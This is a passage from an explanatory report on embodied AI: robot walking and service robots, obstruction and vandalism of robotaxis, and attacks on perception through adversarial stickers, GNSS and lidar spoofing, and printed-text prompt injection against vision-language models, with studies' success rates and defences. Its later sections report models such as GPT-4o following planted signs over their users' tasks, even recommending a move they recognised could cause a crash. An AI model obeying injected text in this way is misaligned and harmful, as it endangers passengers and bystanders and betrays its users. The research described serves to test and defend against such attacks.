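They are also far too slow. Astra needed 250 answers, averaging about 40 seconds each, to make a simulated robot walk for 30 seconds. This took 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, and the researchers had to keep pausing the simulation. A real robot that started to topple would fall before the first answer arrived.

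### Mud, sand and mountain paths

Legged robots show almost the reverse pattern. Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts to walk a simulated robot through an obstacle course, but small specialised networks had learned to walk over rough ground years earlier. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. It then crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water without cameras or prior practice on any of them. Miki and colleagues (2022) added sensors that measure the shape of the ground, and the robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

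Walking suits this kind of training because a simulator can generate any number of slopes and steps, and a fall is a clear sign of failure. The robot also repeats one skill with feet that keep the same shape, whereas a gripper has to handle objects as different as cups, cloth and cables.

Placing a foot also requires less accuracy than inserting a plug. As an invented example, suppose a robot's placement error along one direction has a standard deviation of one centimetre. Nearly every step will be accurate enough if a foothold works anywhere within five centimetres of the target, but only about 8% of attempts to insert a plug will be if it must be within one millimetre of its socket.

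Off-road vehicles had an early success too. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency. The winning car, described in *Stanley* (Thrun and colleagues, 2006), used lasers to find safe ground nearby and a camera to look for the same colours farther ahead, so it learned what the track looked like as it drove. However, the organisers supplied a route of satellite coordinates, with a width and speed limit for each stretch.

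Open ground may not bear a robot's weight, a hazard that roads mostly lack. The Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Lasers and stereo cameras can miss this hazard because they measure the shape of a surface, and a crust over loose sand can have the same shape as rock.

Engineers therefore describe off-road conditions differently. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) describe a NATO standard for estimating the probability of crossing a piece of terrain from its soil, moisture, slope and vegetation. An ordinary operational design domain would only classify the terrain as inside or outside the limits. Farm machines have to work as well as drive, and a harvester's speed depends on the crop, which changes as it grows. Felske and colleagues found no standard way to state such limits and proposed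 their own framework.

Mars rovers can do a lot without lanes, satellite positioning or quick human help. A radio signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach them. Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotics Is Driving Perseverance Rover's Progress on Mars*, report that the rover's own software assessed the ground for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. But Perseverance drives slowly, meets no traffic, and can stop whenever its software is uncertain.

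### Robots in service

Some robots now do paid work in ordinary buildings, usually with human support. Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's models to run laundry-folding robots in laundromats and homes. Physical Intelligence says that Weave's remote specialists intervene when a robot has trouble. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that one of these robots worked by itself 92% of the time at a dry cleaner's.

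A robot that needs a person for the other 8% of the time saves a lot of labour if one person can look after several robots. If one specialist covers five robots and each independently needs help 8% of the time, two or more will need help at once about 5% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. A delay does little harm when the robot is folding a shirt, which is one reason laundry is a sensible place to start.

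Humanoid robots for the home have depended on people more heavily. In *I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You. It's Still Part Human* (2025), Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tested NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, before it went on sale. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout her test. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The test shows that a video of a robot doing housework is weak evidence of autonomy unless the maker states who was in control. It is a poor guide to what NEO can do today, because it took place more than a year ago and involved an unfinished product.

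Pavement delivery robots have been used much more. Starship Technologies, which runs small six-wheeled robots in towns and on university campuses, said in October 2025 that it had made more than nine million deliveries. Its robots avoid most of the difficulty of handling objects because people load the food and customers take it out.

Remote staff have sometimes done much of the driving for delivery robots. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia sent Kiwibot's campus robots new directions every five to ten seconds. Delivery robots can therefore differ considerably in how independently they operate, and a count of deliveries does not show this difference.

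The failures of delivery robots tend to involve other people's use of the pavement. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, describes crossing a street in Pittsburgh while a Starship robot stood on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. The lights were about to change. The robot was waiting to cross, so its designers probably intended it to stand still. Like the Waymo car on Oak Street, it got in the way by not moving, but Ackerman was in the road when it blocked her.

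### Is touch the missing ingredient?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, argues that the approach most companies are taking will not overcome humanoids' clumsiness. He criticises companies that hope to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. Kirsh's essay about earwigs was a response to Brooks's early work on insect-like robots.

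Brooks argues that more video will not make up for the lack of touch data. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video records none of their signals. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, despite seeing it perfectly well. Speech and image recognition did learn from huge amounts of data, but they built on decades of work on how to record sound and pictures, and nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

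People who expect more data to be enough can point to what robots already do with little or no sense of touch. π0.7 folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables with two-finger grippers, guided by cameras and the positions of its joints. Close-up views from wrist cameras may supply some of the information that a fingertip would. Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that robots begin to benefit from videos of people as their models get larger. If that trend continues, a small model's failure to learn from video doesn't mean a large one will fail too.

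The evidence so far partly supports each side. Robots without touch can fold and peel, which is more than one would expect from Brooks's argument. This does not refute the argument, because π0.7 learned largely from recordings of robots and not from video alone. The hardest tasks are still those where touch should matter most. In X2Real, plugging in a charger and driving a screw often had success rates near zero. The Galbot Team found that Astra struggled to coordinate a hand's fingers while turning an object. A direct test would be to train the same model on such tasks with and without touch sensors, using the same number of demonstrations.

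If Brooks is right, a robot would have this problem even in the tidiest kitchen, because better lighting or fixed places for the cups would not help it sense how hard it was gripping one. A warehouse can avoid much of the difficulty by putting goods in standard containers, but a household that wants help with buttons, jar lids and tangled cables would have to wait for robots with better hands.

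## Can people stop a robotaxi by obstructing it?

A person can stop a robotaxi by deliberately standing in front of it. The car is able to drive and has permission to use the street, but its makers built it to stop for people, so better cameras would not free it. Protesters and vandals in several American cities have taken advantage of this, with results ranging from a ten-minute delay to a burnt-out car.

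### The cone protests of 2023

In the summer of 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. A car would not move again until somebody removed the cone. The cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The group wanted to draw attention to an upcoming vote by California's Public Utilities Commission on whether both companies could run paid services across the city at all hours.

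The members objected to companies using their city as a testing ground, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). They also complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. City records partly supported this complaint, as police and fire officials had counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue operations, for example by running over fire hoses.

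Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one night in July as they stopped three cars in about an hour and a half. The group had agreed to avoid bus stops, cars with passengers and cars in the middle of junctions, and not to take cones that marked real hazards. The rules did not always work, and the members failed to see a passenger through the dark windows of one Waymo car. The passenger swore at them. They stopped about ten vehicles on their busiest night that week, and they sometimes caught the same Cruise car more than once.

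The members found that company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes. Waymo called the protests vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. Cruise said that obstructing its cars risked causing congestion for local residents, but also that the protests had little impact on its fleet (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

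The city's transport agency was unhappy with both sides. It repeated its concerns about disabled driverless cars and said it did not endorse anything that might increase their number. This is a fair objection to the tactic, because a car disabled by a cone can block a bus just as one with a software fault can. The group's rules about bus stops and junctions reduced this risk but did not remove it.

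### Fires, eggs and trapped passengers

On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo car, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside it, according to *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024). The car burned with nobody in it, and the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) records no injuries.

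On 8 June 2025, people at protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles set fire to at least five Waymo cars. The passengers had already got out, a company spokesman told Fortune (2025). According to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025), the fires spread to the lithium-ion batteries, which passed 1,000 degrees Celsius and gave off hydrogen fluoride, a gas that burns the lungs. The fires therefore put bystanders and firefighters at some risk. Waymo did not think the protests were about the company, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025), and people also burned Lime's rental scooters.

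Attacks on occupied cars are more frightening, though they usually do less damage. In January 2026 Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco when a man stopped their Waymo car, punched its windows, tried to lift it and threatened to kill them for giving money to a robot. They called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told the passengers it would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that they would be safe with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the attacker on. This distracted him, and when he moved away, the car drove off. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* adds that a police report supported Fulop's account.

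That May, two people attacked a robotaxi in the city's Marina district for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen in front of its passenger, Sherman Watson. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

People who obstruct a robotaxi are sometimes targeting the passenger rather than the car. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stayed stopped for a while after they left. The passenger told KQED that it lasted a few minutes and that support staff contacted her repeatedly.

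In Denver, one man appears to have stopped Waymo cars about 30 times since the company started its service there in September 2026. He blocks them with his car and traffic cones, and throws eggs at them, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf). His car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove it. Waymo had to take the cars out of service for cleaning. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the total cost at roughly $2,000, or about $67 a car.

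### Why the cars stay where they are

A person close to a robotaxi may be attacking it, crossing the road, or bending down to pick up a dropped phone. If one such person in 10,000 is an attacker, a detector as accurate as the hypothetical one described earlier would be right about only one in eleven of its alarms, approximately. A car that drove off at every alarm would do so beside about ten harmless people for each attacker it escaped.

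Developers generally err towards stopping. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who studied open-source driving software, told KQED that developers can make a car as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. As a result, the car sometimes fails to drive normally when it would be safe. Wan did not study Waymo's or Cruise's software, and neither company answered KQED's questions about the cones.

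Cones work for a related reason, since a cone usually warns of a hole, a hose or a worker ahead. The man in Denver was using cones to hold Waymo's cars in place in the same autumn that California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways for entering closed lanes. Software that gave less weight to cones would help in Denver but make the freeway problem worse. Waymo needs software that can tell a road crew's cone from a prankster's, which is part of the wider problem of false signs.

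A taxi driver can often tell the difference at a glance, and can also get out and move the cone, talk to an angry man or reverse away from him. A robotaxi has nobody to do this, and Waymo's software does not let a passenger take the wheel. The restriction makes sense, because the passenger may be drunk or have no licence, and would be driving in a panic with people standing around the car.

Remote staff could in principle supply the missing judgment, but they see the street only through the car's cameras, with a delay, and could easily miss a foot beside a wheel or a hand caught in a door handle. Waymo's specialist team can move a stopped car remotely, so the attacker in January could not have held Fulop's car without a permission limit, Waymo's rule against moving a car near people, and he would have found it harder to hold a machine that was not built to be careful.

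The Denver man's own car is different because it physically blocks the way. A human driver would also have to stop for a Toyota parked across the lane, at least until there was room to reverse.

### How many cars can a group hold?

It is easy to stop one car and much harder to stop a fleet. If people stop *r* cars an hour and each car stays stopped for *w* hours, the average number of cars held at any moment is

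*N* = *r* × *w*

On the night that Mission Local described, the group stopped about two cars an hour. If staff had freed each one after ten minutes, the average number held would have been

2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33

or a third of a car. That summer Waymo was running about 100 cars in San Francisco at a time, and Cruise ran 300 at night. To hold a tenth of those 400 cars, protesters would have had to make 240 stops an hour, which would have taken 120 groups of the same size and speed.

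The result depends heavily on how quickly staff arrive. Ten minutes was at the fast end of what the group saw, and if each recovery had taken an hour, 20 groups could have kept the same 40 cars stopped. The formula also covers only the robotaxis, but one stopped car in a narrow street can delay a bus full of people, so the public can lose more time than the company does.

The thirty Denver incidents are very few compared with Waymo's total trips. At half a million trips a week across all its cities, the company provided about six million in the roughly twelve weeks after the Denver launch, or 200,000 for each incident. The rate in Denver itself must be higher, since only some of those trips took place there.

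Waymo describes attacks like the one on Fulop as rare. It provided 15 million trips in 2025. To use an invented figure, if attackers had trapped passengers on 100 of those trips, the rate would be one in 150,000, and a commuter who took two trips a day could expect to be trapped about once in 200 years. But several of the known attacks happened late at night, so the risk is probably not spread evenly. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy, which seems reasonable.

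### Did obstruction change where the cars run?

The table compares the main cases. "None known" means that the published accounts describe no change to the service as a result.

| Case | Cars | Time held | Who bore the cost | Change to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone protests, San Francisco, July 2023 | Up to about ten a night | Ten minutes or more | Companies and other traffic | None known |
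| Chinatown fire, February 2024 | One | Destroyed | Waymo | None known |
| Los Angeles fires, June 2025 | At least five | Destroyed | Waymo | Pauses in parts of two cities |
| San Francisco attack, January 2026 | One | About six minutes | Three passengers | None known |
| San Francisco attack, May 2026 | One | About ten minutes | One passenger and Waymo | None known |
| Denver eggings, autumn 2026 | About 30 incidents | Not reported | Waymo | Cars withdrawn for cleaning |

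After the Los Angeles fires, Waymo stopped serving the city's downtown but continued elsewhere in the region. It told 404 Media (2025) that it had temporarily disabled its cars' ability to drive into downtown. It also suspended service in part of San Francisco, according to SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations* (2025). The attackers physically stopped only a handful of cars, but Waymo expected further attacks and kept the rest away by withdrawing their permission to drive in those areas.

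The threat of having its cars destroyed therefore made Waymo change its service, which dozens of harmless stops had not done. The effect was local, though, and floods and freeway closures have since kept Waymo's cars off far more road than protesters have.

The cone protests also did not stop the commission from voting 3–1 in August 2023 to let both companies carry passengers like taxis at all hours. Regulators responded more to crashes. The DMV made Cruise halve its fleet that month after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise had to take its cars off the roads later that year after a crash injured a pedestrian, as Mollman notes.

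The effect on public opinion is harder to measure. One of the group's posts received about 4.6 million views, and about 35 news organisations asked for interviews. The protest may have made more people aware that a state commission, rather than their own city government, was deciding the matter. Manissa Maharawal, who studies protests against technology companies in San Francisco, told KQED that companies test products there with very little input from residents. But many residents wanted the service, and Taylor reports that Waymo had a waiting list of more than 80,000 people that summer.

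The people who cheered on Fulop's attacker show that hostility to the cars can outweigh concern for the passengers. Waymo has operated for years despite such hostility, but a company would probably find it harder to get permission to expand if most voters shared it.

A crowd can stop robotaxis without meaning to. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled after the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026, when most people were just trying to get home. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and had ended up immobile in traffic lanes. According to Barmann, he asked for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach to such events. The crowd stopped far more cars than Safe Street Rebel did with traffic cones on its busiest night.

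### Prosecutions and new laws

Prosecutors have acted mainly when someone damaged a car. After the Chinatown fire, police identified a 14-year-old suspect and the district attorney filed charges. The district attorney also charged a man with four counts of vandalism for incidents in July and August 2025 (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In the last incident, he allegedly stamped on the windscreen of an occupied car until it caved in. He was already on release in other felony cases, one involving damage to a Waymo car, so the threat of prosecution may not have deterred him.

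MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo car in East Hollywood. Waymo also sued two Bay Area residents in 2024, according to Westword.

Obstruction is harder to prosecute when it causes no damage. Denver's district attorney declined to charge the man with the eggs because his office saw no damage and therefore no crime. The office was still collecting evidence and planned to work with the city attorney on other legal ways to stop him. Waymo said there was damage, because it had paid for cleaning and lost the use of the cars. The legal position of someone who holds up a car without scratching it is therefore uncertain, even if the delay affects a whole street.

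Passengers can also struggle to pursue a case. San Francisco police classified the May attack as malicious mischief, an offence against property, although Watson had thought his life was in danger. Waymo refused to give him the car's video footage. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Waymo often mentions its cameras as a protection for riders, but they would protect riders better if riders could use the recordings.

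California's newest laws deal with the companies' conduct. Assembly Bill 1777 has let police issue notices to robotaxi companies for moving violations since 1 July 2026 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Another bill, SB 1246, concerns what happens after a car stops. Conklin (2026) argues for it on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Existing law did not require companies to send anyone when a car caused an obstruction, so local emergency crews might have to deal with it.

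The bill sets standards for remote staff and local incident technicians, and includes requirements for manual override systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). The legislature passed it and sent it to the governor. In the formula above, nearby technicians would reduce *w*, the time each car stays stopped. This would limit the effect of obstruction without making the cars less careful around people.

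City officials have also gained some control over where the cars go during unrest. In June 2025 Waymo withdrew its cars with guidance from the Los Angeles police. California's emergency officials can now close an area to the cars electronically, but this helps only before a crowd has surrounded a car, because a surrounded car cannot leave.

### Should a car drive away from an attacker?

Fulop argues that passengers deserve more protection than locked doors and someone on the phone. A taxi driver would have driven away, but Waymo's rule let the attacker decide how long the passengers stayed.

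Other riders have found the locked car reassuring. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, was in a Waymo car in Los Angeles when five men on electric bicycles surrounded it, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He told The Star that he had felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The woman whose car two men blocked in 2024 still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing car with a driver.

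Much of the disagreement comes down to two risks. Let *a* be the chance that somebody in the car suffers a serious injury if it stays put during a real attack, and *b* the chance that driving off seriously injures somebody beside it. If a share *s* of the apparent attacks are real, driving off causes fewer injuries when

*s* × *a* > *b*

or *s* > *b* / *a*. Suppose *a* is one in 100 and *b* one in 200. Driving off is then better only if more than half of the apparent attacks are real. Software that was right one time in eleven would do more harm than good, but a person who was right nine times in ten would prevent injuries. These figures are invented, and the sum counts an injury to an attacker the same as one to a passenger, which not everybody would accept.

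This favours letting a trained person decide, with help from the passengers. Fulop and his companions were on the phone to Waymo while a man shouted that he wanted to kill them, so there was little doubt about his intent. A limited rule could let specialist staff move the car slowly when the cameras show a clear path and somebody is attacking from the side. That rule would not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, because bicycles surrounded his car and it could only have moved by pushing through people.

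Another option is to keep the cars out of places where attacks are more likely. The woman in the 2024 case suggested that Waymo could avoid the Tenderloin and parts of SoMa, two central San Francisco districts with many people in the streets. This would protect some passengers, but everybody who lives there would lose the service because of what a few people did.

A horn button for passengers would be a much smaller change. Watson wanted one during the May attack, and Fulop's car got away only because noise from bystanders distracted the man hitting it. Sounding a horn does not move the car or injure anyone, so the safety reasons for keeping the car stopped do not apply, though bored passengers would also misuse the button.

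## Can altered signs and signals mislead an embodied system?

Machines rely on markers such as stop signs, lane lines and cones, but usually can't check who put them there. Anyone who can place or alter a marker therefore has some influence over every machine that relies on it, without changing the machine's abilities or permissions. A cone on the bonnet only stops a robotaxi, but a false sign might send it somewhere else.

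An altered sign can make recognition software misidentify the sign or miss it. False light or radio signals can make a car's sensor data show an object that isn't there, or shift the car's estimate of its position. A machine that uses a language model may also treat words it reads in the street as an instruction.

### Stickers on signs

Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A research classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The classifier only had to name the sign, whereas a car must first find it in a street scene. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), disputed that the result extended to software that finds signs in a scene. *Fooling a Real Car with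 Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported that altered signs had misled one commercial car in real driving.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how common the problem was. They drove the cars at five miles an hour on a closed rooftop car park, past stop signs and speed limit signs carrying patterns from three published attacks. Each pattern was meant to hide the sign, and it counted as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns to work on public models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

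Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. With only three runs per combination, a pattern that works half the time would still fail every run one time in eight, but luck is unlikely to explain all 84 failures. The cars had driver assistance rather than full automated driving systems, so the result is only indirect evidence about robotaxis.

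Wang and colleagues think that memory is one reason the laboratory results carried over so poorly. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute. They cleared it only after passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. To make the car register a false sign, it has to work only once. If an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, then

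*P*(real sign stays hidden) = *p*ⁿ

*P*(false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 6, hiding a sign has a 1.6% chance of working and faking one has a 98.4% chance. The real gap is probably smaller, because successive views of a sign look alike. When Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to one published pair of attacks on research models, hiding a sign worked 12.4% of the time and faking one 64.2%.

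Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that failed twice did remember them. The commercial software may have differed too much from the public models.

More recent attacks are harder to notice. In physical tests, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used infrared light, which people can't see, to make sign classifiers misread signs. Cameras are often a car's only means of reading a sign. Lidar can help confirm that there is a board at the roadside, but it may not be able to read it.

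Better training helps to some extent. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four networks on photographs of a real speed limit sign with a printed pattern attached. A new training method raised correct readings from 6 out of 16 to 12 out of 16. The researchers did not test the method on a vehicle or against a pattern designed to defeat the retrained networks.

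### False distances and false positions

A plain carpet like the one in Horswill's laboratory gives stereo cameras no features to match. Stripes give them many, but each stripe looks like its neighbours, so the software may match the wrong ones. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can make a camera system misjudge how far away an obstacle is. A car with lidar has a separate distance measurement to compare with the camera's estimate.

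Spoofing misleads satellite positioning with counterfeit signals that the receiver processes as real. Jamming, which is common in war, instead drowns out the real signals. Gradual spoofing is especially hard to detect because the false shift is at first smaller than the normal positioning error. A drift of five centimetres a second adds up to three metres after a minute, almost the width of a lane.

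In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) look for such drift by comparing the movement implied by the satellite signal with the movement measured on board. Their detector reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98 on two of three sets of recordings from real vehicles. An F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Attacks are presumably very rare on ordinary roads, so most of the detector's alarms there could be false.

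A careful attacker might also pass such a check by keeping the false route consistent with the car's real movements and the road network. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore proposes also comparing the satellite data with camera images. It notes that attackers often need to know where the car is and where it is going, which makes a stranger's car harder to attack.

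Waymo's cars find their position by matching sensor data to a stored map, so a false satellite signal alone would probably affect them less. But false lidar data can disrupt this kind of matching. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used laser interference to add false points to lidar scans, which shifted the estimated position in real urban and indoor surroundings. Their defence compares the estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. Many vehicles already carry these sensors, and outsiders cannot easily feed them false data. However, their errors build up over time, so they can check a position for a while but cannot replace the map.

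A false reading does not necessarily cause a driving error. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces the steps from a false lidar signal to a collision. In many cases the signal matters only if lidar dominates the combined estimate from all the sensors, and some attacks also depend on the traffic situation. Relying less on each sensor makes the car harder to mislead through any one of them, but a correct warning from one sensor may then not be enough to make the car brake.

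### When a machine reads words as commands

A robot that uses a vision-language model can read a notice that nobody prepared it for. This ability also exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes the physical world as a "prompt channel" for such robots.

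In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL to test whether signs with printed text could redirect drones and vehicles. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a particular police car, and a driving system had to choose its next action. The researchers also printed signs and placed them in view of a small robot car whose path was blocked. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover images not used to design the signs.

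| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | Simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | Street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | Real robot | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | Real robot | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

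InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so the attack's success rates overstate the effect of the signs on it. In the driving task, the signs raised its rate of wrong answers by about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o did better without a sign but was easier to redirect, possibly because it reads text better. In separate simulated flights, a drone always landed on the safer roof without a sign but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

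GPT-4o's explanations in the robot car test show that it recognised that moving forward could cause a crash, but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe. Waymo's school-bus fault was similar in that the cars detected the bus but then gave something else priority, so better cameras would not fix either problem.

The attackers in *CHAI* knew the robot's task and its model's standing instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked models without knowing the user's request. They tested ten models in simulation and six on a real ground vehicle, where printed text changed the navigation output in 80% to 98% of trials. The effect weakened with distance, and for GPT-4o the rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five.

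Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the attacker's chosen word. That is reasonable for navigation, where the model picks from a short list of actions. In their question-answering tests, however, a reply that quoted the sign and rejected it would also have counted as a success, so the success rates for those tests may be too high.

Newer models still have this weakness. The attack in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which put text into images, succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study did not involve robots, and all three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which controlled robot arms in the tests described earlier.

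Words can also mislead a robot without giving it an order. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the names of household objects in simulated homes. In 67.8% of 59 trials, the robot mistook another object for the one it had to fetch. The robot saved the error in its map of the home and kept it after the sticker was out of view, so memory prolonged a single mistake, as it did with the false road signs.

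The robot could make this mistake because the researchers had added CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words in a shared numerical form, where a picture of the word "cup" can resemble a cup. The robot's original recognition software does not compare pictures and words this way, so it could not have made the same mistake. CLIP lets a robot look for objects outside a fixed list, but this flexibility also makes it vulnerable to being misled by labels.

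### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against written commands is to ignore all text, but a robot that did so would miss real warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on an image-editing program that used GPT-4o. The filter blocked every misleading instruction and every helpful one.

Their alternative splits the work into three steps. One model call lists the text in the scene, another judges whether it is a legitimate warning, and a third plans the action. With this method, misleading text succeeded less than 6% of the time in the same program, which still followed at least 80% of helpful text. They also demonstrated the method on a real robot arm. Without it, the arm ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved a toy, and in another trial refused a harmless request because of words in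 a nearby artwork. The arm handled both cases correctly when it used the method.

Three calls take longer than one. If each takes half a second (an invented figure), a car doing 30 miles an hour covers about 20 metres before it has a plan, instead of about seven with one call. The delay matters little for a robot putting away toys but could rule out the method for a car that has to react quickly.

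A map can also help a car detect a false sign, since a stop sign in the middle of a motorway is unlikely to be real. But genuine temporary signs are missing from the map too. If a fleet met 1,000 unmapped signs, 999 from real roadworks and one fake, a rule to ignore unmapped signs would avoid the fake but also make the cars ignore 999 real warnings. Such a rule would probably do far more harm than good, since Waymo's cars have already entered closed freeway lanes without anyone trying to mislead them.

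Another possibility is to accept instructions only from people the machine can identify. Burbano and colleagues point out that this can work in a household, where the robot can recognize the residents, but not on a public street. A car may have to follow directions from a road worker it has never encountered.

*From bits to atoms* recommends treating a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion and keeping it separate from the software that controls safety. Waymo does something similar by separately checking each proposed path against physics and traffic law. In one *CHAI* example, a sign made the driving model choose a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. A working collision check should block that turn, but it would not stop a drone from following the wrong car or a robotaxi from turning unnecessarily into an empty street, because neither action is physically dangerous in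 itself.

Sometimes the physical world prevents a misled robot from carrying out its plan. For example, a robot may plan to take a cup from a cupboard, but it can't if the cupboard is empty. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu and Wang (2026) gave robot planners false descriptions of their surroundings. Compared with earlier attacks, this raised the success rate by up to 89% for changing the plan and by up to 44% for changing what the robot did.

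### Does reading make a machine less dependent on its surroundings?

Reading lets a machine work in places that nobody has prepared for it, because it can use the notices and labels that people write for one another. A delivery robot that understands "use the side entrance" needs no updated map, and a household robot that can read labels needs no printed codes on the shelves.

An embodied system that relies on written signs becomes more dependent on the honesty of whoever writes them. The fence that separates people from a warehouse cart also keeps them from changing the codes on the floor, but a public street has no fence to keep people from altering its signs.

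A false detour sign can mislead human drivers too, but they differ in what they notice and believe, while one sign may mislead a whole fleet of self-driving vehicles. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) points out that altering a scene can affect any vehicle whose camera passes it, whereas tampering with one vehicle's camera affects only that vehicle.

The high success rates against language models probably overstate the present danger to robotaxis. The tests used general-purpose models with few other checks, and many of the attacks in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) have only been tried in simulation. Waymo's vision-language model is only one part of its system, but it matters most in unusual scenes, such as a sudden road closure, where the map is least likely to be up to date and a handwritten sign may be the best information available. A car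 could drive into the closure if it ignored the sign, but if it always obeyed such signs, anyone could redirect it with a fake one.

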